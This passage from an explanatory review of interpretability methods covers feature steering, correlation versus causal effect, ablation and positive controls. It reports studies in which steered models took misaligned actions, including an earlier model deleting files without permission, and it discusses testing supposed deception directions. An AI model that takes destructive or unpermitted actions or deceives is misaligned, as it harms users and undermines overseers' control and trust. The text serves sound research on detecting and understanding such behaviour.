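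Weakening and strengthening the feature both made the search less frequent, but for different reasons. The model carried on with the task by ordinary means when the feature was weakened, whereas strengthening it often made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, but further strengthening suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and its wrongness. A researcher who tried only one strength, or recorded only how often the search occurred, could easily misunderstand the feature's role.

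### When correlation and effect disagree

The features that best predict a behaviour are not always the best for changing it. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked features by common statistics, such as the difference in average activation, and steered with the top 100. They then kept the top 50 and replaced the other 50 with a random sample from roughly the next 100 ranks. They repeated this 32 times on each task, and some of the new sets worked better than the original top 100.

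Some random sets would probably do better by chance even if the ranking were useful, so this result mainly shows that the order is unreliable below the first 50 features. The ranking still had some value, since the features most similar to a trained probe's direction consistently ranked near the top. When Liu and colleagues replaced some of the selected features with close neighbours of the others, success rates rose by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

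In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using a self-driving model. They edited road images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add pedestrians, and kept the car's recent motion and intended route the same so that each edited image and its original formed a matched pair. For the features that responded most to each edit, they also measured how much strengthening the feature alone made the car brake.

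The two measurements correlated at only 0.172, and their signs agreed in 61% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A feature's response to the image therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking, though Gagvani and colleagues describe the relationship as consistently positive. Group identity can't explain the mismatch, because the comparison used matched pairs. A feature may respond to a red light without affecting braking much, or it may affect braking only in combination with other features. Flaws in the edited images may also have weakened the correlation.

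Anthropic similarly found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and how steering with that feature affected misaligned actions. Individual features often had different effects before and after post-training, so a researcher who measures a feature's effect in one model can't assume it has the same effect in another.

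Steering results sometimes agree with differences in activation. In the same investigation, steering with directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made an earlier version of the model more likely to take destructive actions, like deleting files without permission. These directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in otherwise similar transcripts.

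In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) tested different kinds of features separately in two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The base version often completed political prompts in a partisan voice, while the Instruct version, trained to follow instructions, gave balanced answers. But a probe trained on tweets by members of Congress placed almost all the Instruct version's activations slightly on the Republican side.

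The main feature behind this lean represented a formal style with numbered points and citations, which was more common in Republican tweets. Five features for partisan policy content were inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. The feature that separated the two parties' tweets was therefore detecting the Instruct model's writing style.

Tam steered the base and Instruct versions of the model with two policy features and three style features. At the highest strength, a feature for attacks on President Biden made the base model call government diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still gave a neutral description. The probe's score moved by exactly the same amount in both versions because adding a vector to an activation changes its dot product with the probe by a fixed amount. This happens whatever the model then writes, so only the generated text can show an effect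 on behaviour.

Tam concludes that training cut the causal connection between the policy features and the output. The experiment is evidence that training weakened the connection, but stronger steering might still change the Instruct model's output. Earlier work that Tam cites reversed the Instruct model's stance in some responses by steering along the whole partisan direction. The new experiment used that direction as its control rather than random directions, so it can't show how much of the change in the base model's text was specific to the features.

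### What an intervention leaves open

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction. The Biden feature was active only sporadically in the unsteered base model, yet adding it changed the answer about diversity programmes.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer sign that several directions can produce the same behaviour. When they trained steering vectors for the same function with different random seeds, the vectors had low cosine similarities with one another. The vectors also differed greatly from the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real function minus the average activation for its codename. If many directions can produce a behaviour, showing that one of them does is weak evidence that the model uses it.

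Ablating a direction comes closer to testing whether the model normally uses it, but the result can also mislead. If either of two directions is enough to produce lying, removing one may have no effect because the other remains. Later layers may also rebuild the removed information. If the direction combines deception with model identity, a change in behaviour could come from removing either one.

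A null result is weak evidence if the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect. Detection depends partly on which layer is tested. When Wang and colleagues trained a single layer, layer 22 worked best for risky choices, but layer 2 worked best for one of the functions. A researcher who tested only layer 22 could miss a mechanism that depends on an early layer. The strength of the intervention also matters, as the average shift for preferred images showed. Small samples limited both Sahoo and colleagues' steering test and Fujisawa and Kondo's crosscoder ablations.

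A positive control makes a null result more convincing. Before testing a supposed deception direction, the researcher can steer the same model, at the same layer and strength, with a direction already known to change some other behaviour. If that direction works and the deception direction doesn't, the null result is better evidence that the deception direction has little effect at that layer and strength. If neither works, the researcher has learned little about deception.
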